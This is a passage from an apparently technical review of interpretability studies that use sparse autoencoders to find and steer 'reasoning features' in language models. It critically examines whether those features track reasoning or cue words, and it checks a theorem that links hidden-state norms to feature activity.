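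Another problem is that the features that differ most between two conditions may not affect the answer. Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested this in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* by applying activation patching to single SAE features instead of whole hidden states. They ran Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The chain-of-thought prompt showed three worked solutions before the problem, while the plain prompt contained only the problem. They replaced some feature activations in the plain run with those from the chain-of-thought run, at the last token of the prompt in layer 2. They then rebuilt the hidden state and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

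Replacing the 20 most different features usually made the correct answer more likely in the larger model, but the effect in the smaller model was erratic and often harmful. Even in the larger model, replacing randomly chosen features often worked better. In one example, the researchers' measure of confidence in the correct answer improved from 1.2 to 4.3. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

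This result weakens the case for labelling only the top few features in a contrast, but it has limits. Neither Pythia model was trained in long reasoning, and layer 2 is very early. The researchers also trained separate SAEs for the two kinds of prompt. If the ranking compared entries across the two dictionaries, the largest differences may have meant little, which would help explain why random choices did so well.

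### Learning features from whole steps

Some researchers treat the step, rather than the token, as the unit of reasoning, because a word like "so" can introduce a conclusion or merely fill a pause. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a separate group at Google DeepMind and the University of Texas, collected responses to 500 mathematics problems from an R1-distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They split each response at the delimiters between steps and used the hidden state at each delimiter to represent its step. They then trained an SAE with only 2,048 features to reconstruct these states. Delimiters can carry massive activations, so some features may reflect attention sinks instead of steps.

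The group calls its method unsupervised because the SAE learns without labels. The labels come in afterwards. GPT-5 classified each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and the researchers looked up which features were most active on each class. They discarded features that were strongly active on more than one behaviour and averaged the remaining reflection features into a single direction w. At the end of each step, they changed the last layer's hidden state along w:

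h′ = h + α · (w·h) · w

With w at length 1, α = −1 removes the part of the hidden state that lies along w, and α = 1 doubles it. On the problems of AIME 2025, the average number of reflection steps changed as follows:

| α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The number of steps follows α closely. The same direction also worked on science and logic questions that were not in the SAE's training data. Removing the direction completely left 81 per cent of the reflection steps, so the model can begin most of them without it.

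The choice of layer also limits what this experiment can show about reasoning. No block follows the last layer, so a change there can only alter the probabilities of the next token. Because the researchers made the change at the end of a step, they may have done little more than make the next step more or less likely to begin with "Wait", and the model would then continue in the style of that opening. A direction that selects an opening word is useful for controlling the output, but the model would be checking its earlier steps elsewhere.

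Another experiment by the same group suggests that much of this reflection contributes little to accuracy. The researchers looked for features that make the model more confident by lowering the entropy of its output, and steered the model with them. On AIME 2025, reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.3 to 20.0 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30. A further test, which adjusted a mixture of three confidence directions for each problem, improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points and reduced the number of tokens by 13.7 per cent. A feature can therefore control how much a model appears to deliberate with little effect on whether it finds the answer.

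In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states over each sentence and used far smaller dictionaries, of 5 to 50 features. The 430,122 sentences came from five reasoning models' responses to MMLU-Pro questions. With so few features, the SAE sorts sentences into broad categories. A language model then named each category from sample sentences and scored the list for consistency, completeness and overlap. By these scores, 10 to 20 categories described the sentences reasonably well, though the researchers had not checked the scoring against human judgement.

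For each category, Venhoff and colleagues optimised a new vector that made a base model, one without reasoning training, more likely to write the sentences that a reasoning model had written. They did this instead of steering with the SAE's own directions, which explain variation in hidden states but may not cause a behaviour. They added the optimised vectors at 37 per cent of the base model's depth. The base model wrote the text, while the reasoning model's hidden states determined which vector to add and when.

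The best result came from Qwen2.5-32B, guided by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. With steering on only 12 per cent of tokens, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 63.4 to 84.4 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent for QwQ-32B. Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 27.8 to 29.6 per cent, while its distilled counterpart reached 79.8 per cent.

Even in the best case, using the right reasoning categories at the right time added only about 7 of the 21 points gained. The researchers had also trained a general vector on randomly chosen reasoning text, which captured features of style such as fuller explanations. That vector alone brought the Qwen model to 76.8 per cent. With the general vector still applied, choosing categories at random gave 77.8 per cent, and replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2 per cent.

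Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models already have most reasoning mechanisms and that later training mainly teaches when to use them. Galichin and colleagues found that reasoning features are almost absent before such training. These findings seem to conflict because the studies tested different things. Galichin and colleagues looked for nearly the same direction in a base model's dictionary, while Venhoff and colleagues looked for any direction that could produce the behaviour, even one the model does not use without steering.

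### The late rise in reasoning features

Most of these studies examine one layer at a time, so they cannot show how the activity of reasoning features changes with depth. *The Tell-Tale Norm* is the exception. For each layer, Zhang and colleagues take the five features with the highest Δz and calculate

layer score = (mean activation of the five on thinking tokens) / (mean activation of the five on non-thinking tokens)

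In Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the score stays fairly low through the early and middle layers, then rises sharply in roughly the last quarter. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the rise starts at about layer 27. In the R1-distilled Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, a clear rise often appears only in the last few layers. The claim that reasoning concentrates in late layers rests partly on this pattern.

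Hidden states grow with depth, and feature activations tend to grow with them. Dividing by the non-thinking activation corrects for this growth. If the five features average 4 on thinking tokens and 2 on non-thinking tokens in one layer, and 16 and 8 in a later layer, the difference rises from 2 to 8 but the ratio stays at 2. The rise in the ratio in late layers is therefore not due only to longer vectors.

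But a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If the later layer's thinking average is 16 and its non-thinking average is 1, the score is 16. If the non-thinking average falls to 0.5, the score doubles to 32, even though the thinking average is unchanged. Features that are almost inactive in direct answers can therefore produce very high scores.

Such features are likely to occur in late layers. Cheng and colleagues chose a middle layer for their study because late layers mostly deal with predicting the next token. A late feature that helps to predict "but" or "thus" would be active in a chain of thought and nearly inactive in a direct answer, which rarely contains those words. The score would then be higher in layers closer to the output, even if the reasoning had happened in much earlier layers.

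Another difficulty is that the features are chosen afresh at each layer, so the curve compares the five best features of layer 10 with a different five, from a different dictionary, at layer 30. Suppose that the differences between thinking and non-thinking add up to 10 in both layers. If this total is spread evenly over 50 features in layer 10, the top five have an average difference of 0.2. If it is concentrated in five features in layer 30, their average is 2. The top five would then suggest a tenfold increase even though the total had not changed. Chen and colleagues found that useful information was spread over many features, which makes this more than a theoretical worry.

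The location of the transition is also less precise than it appears. Zhang and colleagues drew the boundary at three quarters of the depth and checked it with a procedure that picks the split where the average scores before and after differ most. This procedure returns a split for any curve. For the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, it places the transition just before the last value, even though the values double at every step.

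The DeepMind and Texas group found a less abrupt change when they measured how clearly the features for reflection, backtracking and other steps form separate clusters in the R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B. Separation generally increased with depth, declined slightly near the end, and recovered in the last layer. A useful control for the profile in *The Tell-Tale Norm* would be to apply the same feature selection to another contrast, such as formal and informal answers. If those features also surged in the last quarter, the surge would not be specific to reasoning.

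Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen3 and Llama to pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They argue that Qwen's base models had already learned behaviors such as verification and backtracking, so features for these behaviors could form in earlier layers. The Llama models learned them mostly through distillation, which changed only the layers near the output.

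However, the two families differ in other ways that could affect the curve. Qwen3 can answer directly by design, whereas researchers have to force an R1-distilled model to skip its reasoning, as Cheng and colleagues did by keeping the thinking section empty. Forced answers may contain more leftover reasoning, which would increase the denominator and flatten the profile. Researchers could test whether pretraining is the cause with the R1-distilled Qwen models, which share their distillation with the Llama models and much of their pretraining background with Qwen3. If it is, their scores should start to rise about as early as those of Qwen3.

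## Do these features respond to reasoning or to its wording?

Chains of thought differ from other text in vocabulary as well as reasoning, so a feature that is more active on them could be responding to either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested such features in six open models and found none that tracked reasoning independently of wording. However, the models only read the test texts and did not have to solve anything, which limits what the result implies about reasoning.

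### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it passes three tests. It must be reliably active on reasoning in many domains and much less active on other text (reasoning specificity). It must stay inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" (non-spurious correlation). It must stay active on reworded reasoning that keeps the same logic (semantic invariance).

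Two sentences from *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the last two criteria. "Please wait by the entrance" contains a typical backtracking word but no backtracking, while "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word. A feature that responds only to the word "wait" would wrongly activate on the first sentence and fail to activate on the second.

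### Why a sparsity penalty favours cue words

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to learn cues instead of reasoning. They suppose that a hidden state on reasoning text has two parts:

h = a · v₁ + b · g

The first part is a cue, represented by a fixed direction v₁, such as one for "wait", with strength a. The second part represents the content of the reasoning, which differs each time. It is random, with overall strength b spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to one another. The SAE already has a perfect dictionary, with one feature per direction, and only has to choose the activations that minimise the usual SAE training loss, where λ weights the sparsity penalty.

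The best choice moves every activation towards zero by λ/2 and sets any smaller one to exactly zero. The cue therefore keeps an activation of a − λ/2, provided that a is larger than λ/2. The theorem states that the activations for the content have an expected squared length of at most

b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at u.

Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.5 and the content has 100 directions. The cue keeps an activation of 0.75, which preserves 56 per cent of its squared length. Each content direction has a typical strength of 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.25. Since u is 2.5, the bound is 2 × 0.0175 / 2.5 = 0.014, so the SAE keeps at most 1.4 per cent of the content's squared length. With 400 directions, the bound falls below one part in a million.

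Some SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the K largest activations. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for these. If K is 10 and the content has 10,000 directions, the SAE keeps at most about 2.2 per cent of that content.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning content spreads evenly over many directions. If the same content lay along only one of the 100 directions at a time, its activation would be 0.75, the same as the cue's. The theorem doesn't establish which case describes a real model. It also doesn't require v₁ to represent a word, since a stable internal signal that the model is checking its work would survive the penalty equally well. The theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning, but only experiments can show whether a given feature responds to a word.

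### Inserting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues ran their main experiments on two Gemma-3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, at three layers each. They also used layer 19 of the R1-distilled Llama-8B, with the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. They compared web text with two collections of chains of thought, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. Seven layers and two collections gave 14 configurations, and tests with three more models and two other ranking rules brought the total to 22. In each main configuration, they took the 100 features with the largest contrast as candidates.

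The researchers found the words and short phrases on which each candidate feature was most active and inserted a few of them into web text. They typically added three tokens to a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them or replacing existing words, and kept the one with the largest effect.

They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If a feature's average activation rises from 10 to 14 and the standard deviation is 5, d is 0.8. The counts below are totals across the 14 main configurations, so a feature that was a candidate in both collections counts twice.

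| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8 | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 364 (26%) |

Depending on the configuration, between 45 and 90 per cent of candidates belonged to one of the three token-driven classes. (In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, the range was 59 to 94 per cent.) These figures include weak effects, and choosing the best of eight methods makes finding some effect more likely. If only large effects count, the range is 23 to 66 per cent. In the older Gemma-2 models, no more than 8 per cent of candidates showed a large effect.

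Even a large effect doesn't mean the inserted words fully account for a feature's activity. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model at layer 22, inserting the words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The researchers also compared the altered passages with untouched ones, not with passages with the same number of unrelated words inserted, so some of the increase may come from disrupting the text.

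The classification seems reproducible. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the procedure and obtained 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes, compared with 46, 12, 19 and 23 originally.

They also developed a measure that needs no inserted words. It calculates how strongly each of the last 128 tokens influences a feature's activation and how evenly that influence is spread. The score is 0 if all the influence comes from one token and 7 if all 128 contribute equally. Lin and colleagues paired context-dependent features with token-driven ones, and the context-dependent feature scored higher in 73 to 84 per cent of pairs. The two groups thus differ in how much of the text they draw on, as would be expected from Ma and colleagues' classes.

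### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A context-dependent feature might still respond to a style or sentence pattern that a few inserted words can't reproduce. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, examples of text that activated a feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that fits the guess but contains no reasoning, and paraphrases of the reasoning examples that avoid the suspected pattern.

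A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample only if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted only if the activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini made five attempts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop after three successes of each kind. It then gave a final verdict on the feature.

The researchers tested 248 of the 364 context-dependent candidates in this way, and Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. Another 117 features from the three additional models failed.

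Feature 4010 in the smaller Gemma-3 model clearly responds to wording rather than reasoning. It was active on "First, I need to" in solutions to arithmetic problems, and equally active when the same phrase introduced a remark about wiping a table. When Gemini reworded a solution about sharing cookies and left the phrase out, the feature was no longer active.

Some other counterexamples are less convincing. One feature was active on a step-by-step account of painting a room, but Ma and colleagues themselves count deliberate planning as reasoning. The paraphrases often turn a first-person plan ("I need to subtract") into an impersonal explanation. The arithmetic stays the same, but a feature that represents the intention to take a next step could reasonably become inactive.

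The procedure also lacks a positive control. The researchers could have run it on features with an uncontroversial meaning, such as a particular city, to see how many would pass. Three failures in 50 attempts can disqualify a feature that is right 94 per cent of the time, but most features failed much sooner. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and three quarters of these needed no more than two rounds, which means at most ten attempts of each kind.

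A more basic limitation is that the models were only reading. A model can read a finished solution to the cookie problem without working out the answer, and it can draw inferences from a paragraph about painting. The labels "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" describe the text, not what the model computes. The experiment therefore shows that the features are poor detectors of reasoning in text, but it doesn't measure how they behave when the same model has to find an answer. Contrastive selection has the same limitation whenever researchers run it on texts the model did not write.

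The researchers truncated every text to 64 tokens, according to the paper's appendix, and this may also have favoured stock phrases. A chain of thought usually begins by restating the problem and announcing a plan, while checking and backtracking come later. Many of the patterns that Gemini identified, such as "I need to figure out" and "The problem asks", are typical openings.

### Steering the candidate features

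Ma and colleagues also steered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with the three candidates that ranked highest at layer 22 on the mathematics texts. Like Galichin and colleagues, they added each feature's direction at twice its highest observed activation.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 accuracy | GPQA Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
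| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent, a loss of almost two thirds of the model's correct answers and far more than the "minimal changes or degradations" that Ma and colleagues describe. Guessing among the four options would give about 25 per cent, so with features 1053 and 0 the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Such a strong push may simply have disrupted the model's ability to write. Testing several lower strengths, or unrelated features, could have shown whether these directions matter for reasoning in particular.

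Lin and colleagues included such a control for the R1-distilled Llama-8B, the model whose accuracy Galichin and colleagues had improved by steering. Amplifying features that draw on a wide context raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.6 points, compared with 3.8 points for features that depend on few tokens and 3.6 for randomly chosen features. The wide-context features did about as well as a feature chosen by ReasonScore. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from steering itself rather than from what the chosen feature represents, so an improvement after steering is weak evidence that a feature represents reasoning.

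### Whether the criteria are too strict

A feature might contribute to reasoning and still fail all three criteria. For example, a mechanism that carries digits in addition would be inactive in a legal argument and so fail reasoning specificity. In the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 candidate features for mathematics were also among the top 100 for general questions. The overlap may be small because the features reflect the vocabulary of each collection, or because the two kinds of problem require different reasoning. A feature would fail the criteria in either case. The criteria are therefore suitable for testing whether a feature represents reasoning in general, but too strict for testing whether it contributes to one kind of reasoning.

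Semantic invariance raises a similar problem, because the wording of a chain of thought can affect the reasoning. Once a model has written "wait", that word becomes input for everything that follows and may lead the model to check its work. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing the marker that ends a model's thinking with "wait" substantially raised accuracy on competition mathematics. They take this as a warning that a simple word can raise scores without any deeper reasoning mechanism. But the word can't correct an error by itself, so the extra computation after it must have helped.

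A feature that makes "wait" more likely could therefore help show at which token a check begins, even if the check itself takes place elsewhere. To test whether the feature does anything beyond producing the word, researchers could suppress it but force the model to write "wait" anyway. If the model still finds its errors, the feature matters only because it produces the word; if not, it contributes something more. Ma and colleagues' inserted tokens and paraphrases don't distinguish these cases.

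Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern single features selected by contrast. The results do not rule out that some features respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, that reasoning is spread over many features, or that models represent it in a form that no single direction captures. Chen and colleagues found that useful information is spread over many moderately active features, which makes the second possibility realistic.

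*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) provides some evidence that sets of features can track meaning even if individual features follow wording. The study compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases in Gemma-3-27B and found that many of the same SAE features were active on both. A Russian paraphrase shares neither words nor alphabet with the original, so this overlap must come from the content. But this is evidence about meaning in general, and a set of features that captures a sentence's topic may not capture an inference.

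These limits also affect how far the critique applies to earlier studies. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE as Galichin and colleagues but chose their own candidate features, so they did not directly test the 46 that Galichin and colleagues had labelled. They also did not test the features in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, which come from comparing pairs of Qwen3 answers to the same question. Such pairs are more closely matched than chains of thought and web text.

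Zhang and colleagues average the top five features in each layer, but this would not remove the effect of wording if all five respond to connectives. Ma and colleagues found that features in late layers depend more on particular words than features in middle layers do, and Zhang and colleagues' score rises in the late layers.

### How reliable SAE features are in general

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether SAEs find a model's real features. Five of the six authors had also worked on ReasonScore. Because nobody knows a language model's real features, the team built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some directions were active far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only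 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active, which fits Ma and colleagues' argument. Words such as "so" and "but" occur in almost every chain of thought, while a particular pattern of inference may be rare. A dictionary that captures only frequent items would include these words and miss any rare pattern of inference.

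In a second experiment, the researchers trained SAEs on real hidden states from Gemma-2-2B but forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting direction. A language model could describe these features almost as well as ordinary ones (a score of 0.88 against 0.90), and they worked about as well for editing facts. A convincing description is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model uses.

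The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it may seem, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which let training determine up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length. SAEs did worse when the directions stayed fixed. In one design, they explained 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.79 under the looser constraint and 0.85 after full training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

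They also review evidence that SAE features depend on the random starting weights and do not form a single canonical list, so a reasoning feature from one dictionary may have no counterpart in another. Ma and colleagues' negative result is based on only one dictionary per layer, and a different dictionary might contain a feature that passes their tests.

### Features for longer stretches of text

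Some researchers have responded to the problem of wording by training SAEs on units larger than tokens. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) encode each reasoning step as a list of activations. The decoder also receives all the earlier steps, so the list only needs to contain the information that the new step adds.

A small classifier then used these activations to predict whether a step followed logically from the previous ones. On MATH-500 it was right up to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the better of two token-level methods and 55 per cent for always giving the more common answer. The token-level methods were slightly more accurate on the same benchmark at predicting whether a step was correct (86.9 against 86.2 per cent).

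The classifier takes the whole list as input, so Ma and colleagues' objections to single features don't apply directly. But the encoder is a further-trained copy of a small language model, and it processes the step after it has been written. The classifier's success therefore shows that the text contains the information, but doesn't show that the original model uses it when generating the step.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly. They averaged the layer 21 hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE on the averages. They looked for features for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, and tested those features on new texts with the typical cue words removed.

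The backtracking feature still detected 66 per cent of the passages. The corresponding features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5 per cent, although one of the SAEs had performed best on the original texts. This result, from a different model and selection method, supports Ma and colleagues' criticism of token-level features. It also shows that a single feature can detect backtracking without its usual words, at least in text the model reads.

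Averaging over 128 tokens makes such a feature less useful for locating reasoning, because the average can indicate that a passage contains backtracking but not at which token the change of plan occurs. Wang and colleagues also trained these SAEs at only one layer, so their results do not show at what depth a representation of backtracking first appears.

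## The theorem that links the norm to reasoning features

To find reasoning features, researchers have to train a separate SAE for every layer of every model they study. Zhang and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs no training. To justify using the norm, they offer a theorem that the difference in norm between thinking and non-thinking responses bounds the activity of the reasoning features from above and below. In a summary for lay readers, they go further and describe a signal that reveals "exactly where and how hard it is thinking".

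The theorem assumes that the features are labeled correctly. If the selected features respond to connectives, as Ma and colleagues' results suggest they might, then the theorem links the norm to connectives.

### The assumptions

For one question and one layer, let the vector T be the average of the hidden states over all tokens of the thinking response, and let N be the same average for the non-thinking response. Feature i has the direction dᵢ and the activation zᵢ. Zhang and colleagues make the following assumptions, which they checked on Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B. The measured values are averages over the last quarter of the layers.

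| Assumption | In symbols | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| The feature directions have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another | dᵢ · dᵢ ≈ 1, and dᵢ · dⱼ ≈ 0 if i ≠ j | Average overlap 0.0173 |
| The SAE rebuilds hidden states well | ‖h − ĥ‖ ≤ ε | Average error 8.7% |
| The thinking average is a base plus a reasoning component, and the non-thinking average is close to the base alone | T = B + R, N ≈ B | ‖B‖ = 186.1, ‖R‖ = 116.9 |
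| The base and the reasoning component are nearly at right angles | cos(B, R) ≈ 0 | 0.057 |
| Two almost separate sets of features encode B and R | R ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ over the reasoning features | Cosine 0.95 between R and its rebuilt version, from 668 features |

They also assume that the base features are about equally active in both responses, because both responses deal with the same problem.

They justify these assumptions partly by analogy. To support the right angle between B and R, they cite neuroscience evidence that human reasoning works largely independently of core language processing. They describe this assumption as a modelling prior, meaning a starting point that they adopt without deriving it.

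### From activations to the squared norm

The proof starts with a lemma that relates the norm of a single vector to its features. An SAE without an offset rebuilds a hidden state as ĥ = Σ zᵢdᵢ. Multiplying this sum by itself gives

‖ĥ‖² = Σ zᵢ² + Σ zᵢzⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ), where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j

If the directions are exactly at right angles, the second sum is zero and the squared norm equals the sum of the squared activations. Two features with activations 3 and 4 then produce a vector of length √(9 + 16) = 5. If their directions have a dot product of 0.1, the squared norm is 25 + 2 × 3 × 4 × 0.1 = 27.4 and the length is about 5.2.

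The real hidden state also contains a remainder q that the SAE fails to rebuild, so h = ĥ + q and

‖h‖² = ‖ĥ‖² + ‖q‖² + 2 ĥ · q

The last term is largest when q points along ĥ. Since q has a length of at most ε and ĥ a length of at most ‖h‖ + ε, that term cannot exceed 2ε‖h‖ + 2ε². Adding ‖q‖² gives the lemma:

‖h‖² differs from Σ zᵢ² by at most 2ε‖h‖ + 3ε², plus a term for overlapping directions

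Zhang and colleagues call the sum of squared activations the energy of the features. The lemma covers all features, so a token with a high norm has high total energy, but that energy may come from features for grammar, topic or position.

### The two-sided bound

To isolate the reasoning features, the proof compares the two averages. If N equals B exactly, then

‖T‖² − ‖N‖² = ‖B + R‖² − ‖B‖² = ‖R‖² + 2 B · R

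When B and R are nearly at right angles, the last term is small, so the difference in squared norm, G, is close to ‖R‖².

By assumption, the base features are equally active in both responses, so they cancel out and the reasoning features account for R. By the lemma, ‖R‖² is about the sum of the squared differences Δzᵢ over the reasoning features, where Δzᵢ is the contrast score from feature selection.

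The theorem concerns the plain sum of these differences, S = Σ Δzᵢ, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the amount of reasoning activity. For any n numbers that are not negative, the plain sum is at least as large as the square root of the sum of squares, and at most √n times as large. For 3 and 4, the plain sum is 7, which lies between 5 and 5√2 ≈ 7.07. Leaving out constants close to 1, the result is

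√(G − error) ≤ S ≤ √k · √(G + error)

Here k is the number of reasoning features active on a token, and the error is the lemma's error for T plus its error for N.

Using the measured values, ‖R‖² is 116.9² ≈ 13,670 and 2 B · R is 2 × 0.057 × 186.1 × 116.9 ≈ 2,480, so G is about 16,100 and its square root is about 127. The norm of the average hidden state rises from 186 to about 225, or by 21 per cent. If there were no error, S would lie between 127 and 127√k by the theorem.

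### The size of the error term

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the norm difference tightly characterises S when the error is much smaller than G, but they do not calculate the error. A rough calculation is possible from their published figures if their averages are treated as describing a single layer.

The paper gives a reconstruction error of 8.7 per cent without specifying what it is a percentage of. On the most favourable natural reading, the length of q is 8.7 per cent of the length of the hidden state. The lemma's error for one vector is then (2 × 0.087 + 3 × 0.087²) ‖h‖² ≈ 0.197 ‖h‖², which comes to about 9,990 for T and 6,810 for N. The total of 16,800 is more than G, so the lower bound contains the square root of a negative number and places no limit on S. The upper bound rises from 127√k to about 182√k.

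This reading may be too favourable, because the paper also reports cosines between the original and rebuilt states of 0.9932 for thinking and 0.9831 for non-thinking. If the cosine is c, the rebuilt state differs from the original by at least √(1 − c²) of the original's length, whatever the rebuilt state's own length. For these cosines, the minimum difference is 11.6 per cent for thinking and 18.3 per cent for non-thinking. The 8.7 per cent could also refer to squared length, a common way of reporting SAE error, in which case q is about 29 per cent as long as the state.

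| Reading of the reconstruction error | Error term | G |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7% of the length | 16,800 | 16,100 |
| 11.6% and 18.3% of the length, the minimum for the reported cosines | 30,000 | 16,100 |
| 8.7% of the squared length | 72,700 | 16,100 |

On the first reading, the bound fails only narrowly, since an error of 8.3 per cent would leave a tiny positive number under the root. But the theorem's conclusion requires an error far below G. For the error term to be a tenth of G, the SAE would have to reconstruct hidden states to within about 0.9 per cent of their length.

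These are worst-case figures, and the true error is probably smaller. The lemma allows for a remainder that points exactly along the rebuilt state. If the remainder were at right angles to that state, the 8.7 per cent reading would give an error of only about 650. Remainders of single tokens may also partly cancel in the averages T and N. But the sparsity penalty makes activations too small, so some of the remainder does point along the rebuilt state. The calculation therefore shows a gap in the proof, but the norm and the features could still vary together in practice.

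### Near-orthogonal directions and the missing offset

The figure of 16,800 does not include the lemma's term for overlapping directions. Zhang and colleagues consider this term small because the average overlap between two directions is only 0.0173, but random directions overlap about as little. In d dimensions, the average absolute cosine between two random directions is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.0158 for Qwen3-4B (d = 2,560) and 0.0125 for Llama3-8B (d = 4,096). If the 0.0173 is an average of absolute values, the directions in the trained SAEs overlap slightly more than random ones would.

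A small average overlap doesn't make the term small either, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. Suppose 59 features are equally active and every pair overlaps by +0.0173. Each feature has 58 partners, and 58 × 0.0173 ≈ 1, so the overlaps double the squared norm. In a real dictionary, many overlaps are negative and would cancel others, but the proof doesn't rely on this. It replaces (Σ zᵢ)² with m Σ zᵢ², where m is the size of the dictionary, and then drops m as a constant. The paper's experiments use four times as many features as dimensions by default, which makes m 10,240 for Qwen3-4B.

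The proof in the appendix also omits the decoder's learned offset. The main text includes this offset, as is usual for SAEs, and adds it to the weighted directions. With an offset b, the sum of squared activations approximates ‖h − b‖², the squared distance from the offset, rather than ‖h‖². More activity can then shorten the hidden state. Suppose the offset is (10, 0) and a feature has the direction (−1, 0). When the feature is inactive, the rebuilt state is (10, 0) and its norm is 10. At an activation of 4, the state is (6, 0) and its norm is 6.

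Subtracting one average from the other cancels the offset, so R doesn't depend on it. The offset still affects whether a larger R makes T longer, so the proof guarantees that T gets longer by making a separate assumption about the angle between B and R.

### How much the bound leaves open

The factor √k in the upper bound is too small. An SAE is sparse on each token, but S adds up activations that have been averaged over a whole response, and different tokens activate different features. Suppose a response has ten tokens and each activates a different reasoning feature with strength 10. Only one feature is active per token, so k is 1. In the average, however, ten features each have an activation of 1. Their sum is 10, but with k = 1 the theorem's upper bound would be the root of their summed squares, √10 ≈ 3.2.

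The correct factor is the square root of the number of reasoning features that are active anywhere in the response. The last line of the proof comes close to this because it replaces k with the number of all reasoning features, but that contradicts the theorem as stated. It also divides the lower bound by that factor, which is unnecessary because the earlier steps already support a constant close to 1.

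With 668 reasoning features, the factor is √668 ≈ 26. Even without reconstruction error, S could be between 127 and about 3,300. It is near the lower end if one feature accounts for the whole difference and near the upper end if all 668 contribute equally. Two responses with the same norm difference could therefore differ 26-fold in what Zhang and colleagues treat as reasoning activity. If the model spread the same reasoning over more features, S would grow while the norm stayed the same.

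Another limit is that G contains the norm of the average hidden state, whereas the layer plots in *The Tell-Tale Norm* show the average of the individual norms. The first can differ between two responses even when the second is the same. Suppose one response has two tokens with hidden states (3, 4) and (3, −4), and another has two tokens that both have the state (5, 0). All four states have norm 5, so the average norm is the same. But the average states are (3, 0) and (5, 0), with squared norms of 9 and 25. Under the theorem, this difference of 16 would come from added features, although no token has a larger norm.

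The theorem thus doesn't apply to individual tokens, such as a high-norm "but". It doesn't compare layers either, because T and N come from the same layer. Norms grow with depth, which affects both T and N.

### Any added component would do

The proof does not require R to represent reasoning. Suppose researchers compare English and French answers to the same questions, and the average French state equals the average English state plus a vector of length 116.9 at nearly a right angle to it. Every step of the proof still holds with "French" in place of "reasoning". The squared norm rises by about 16,100, and the difference bounds the activity of the French features. A researcher who knew only that the norm had risen could not tell whether the model had begun to reason or had changed language.

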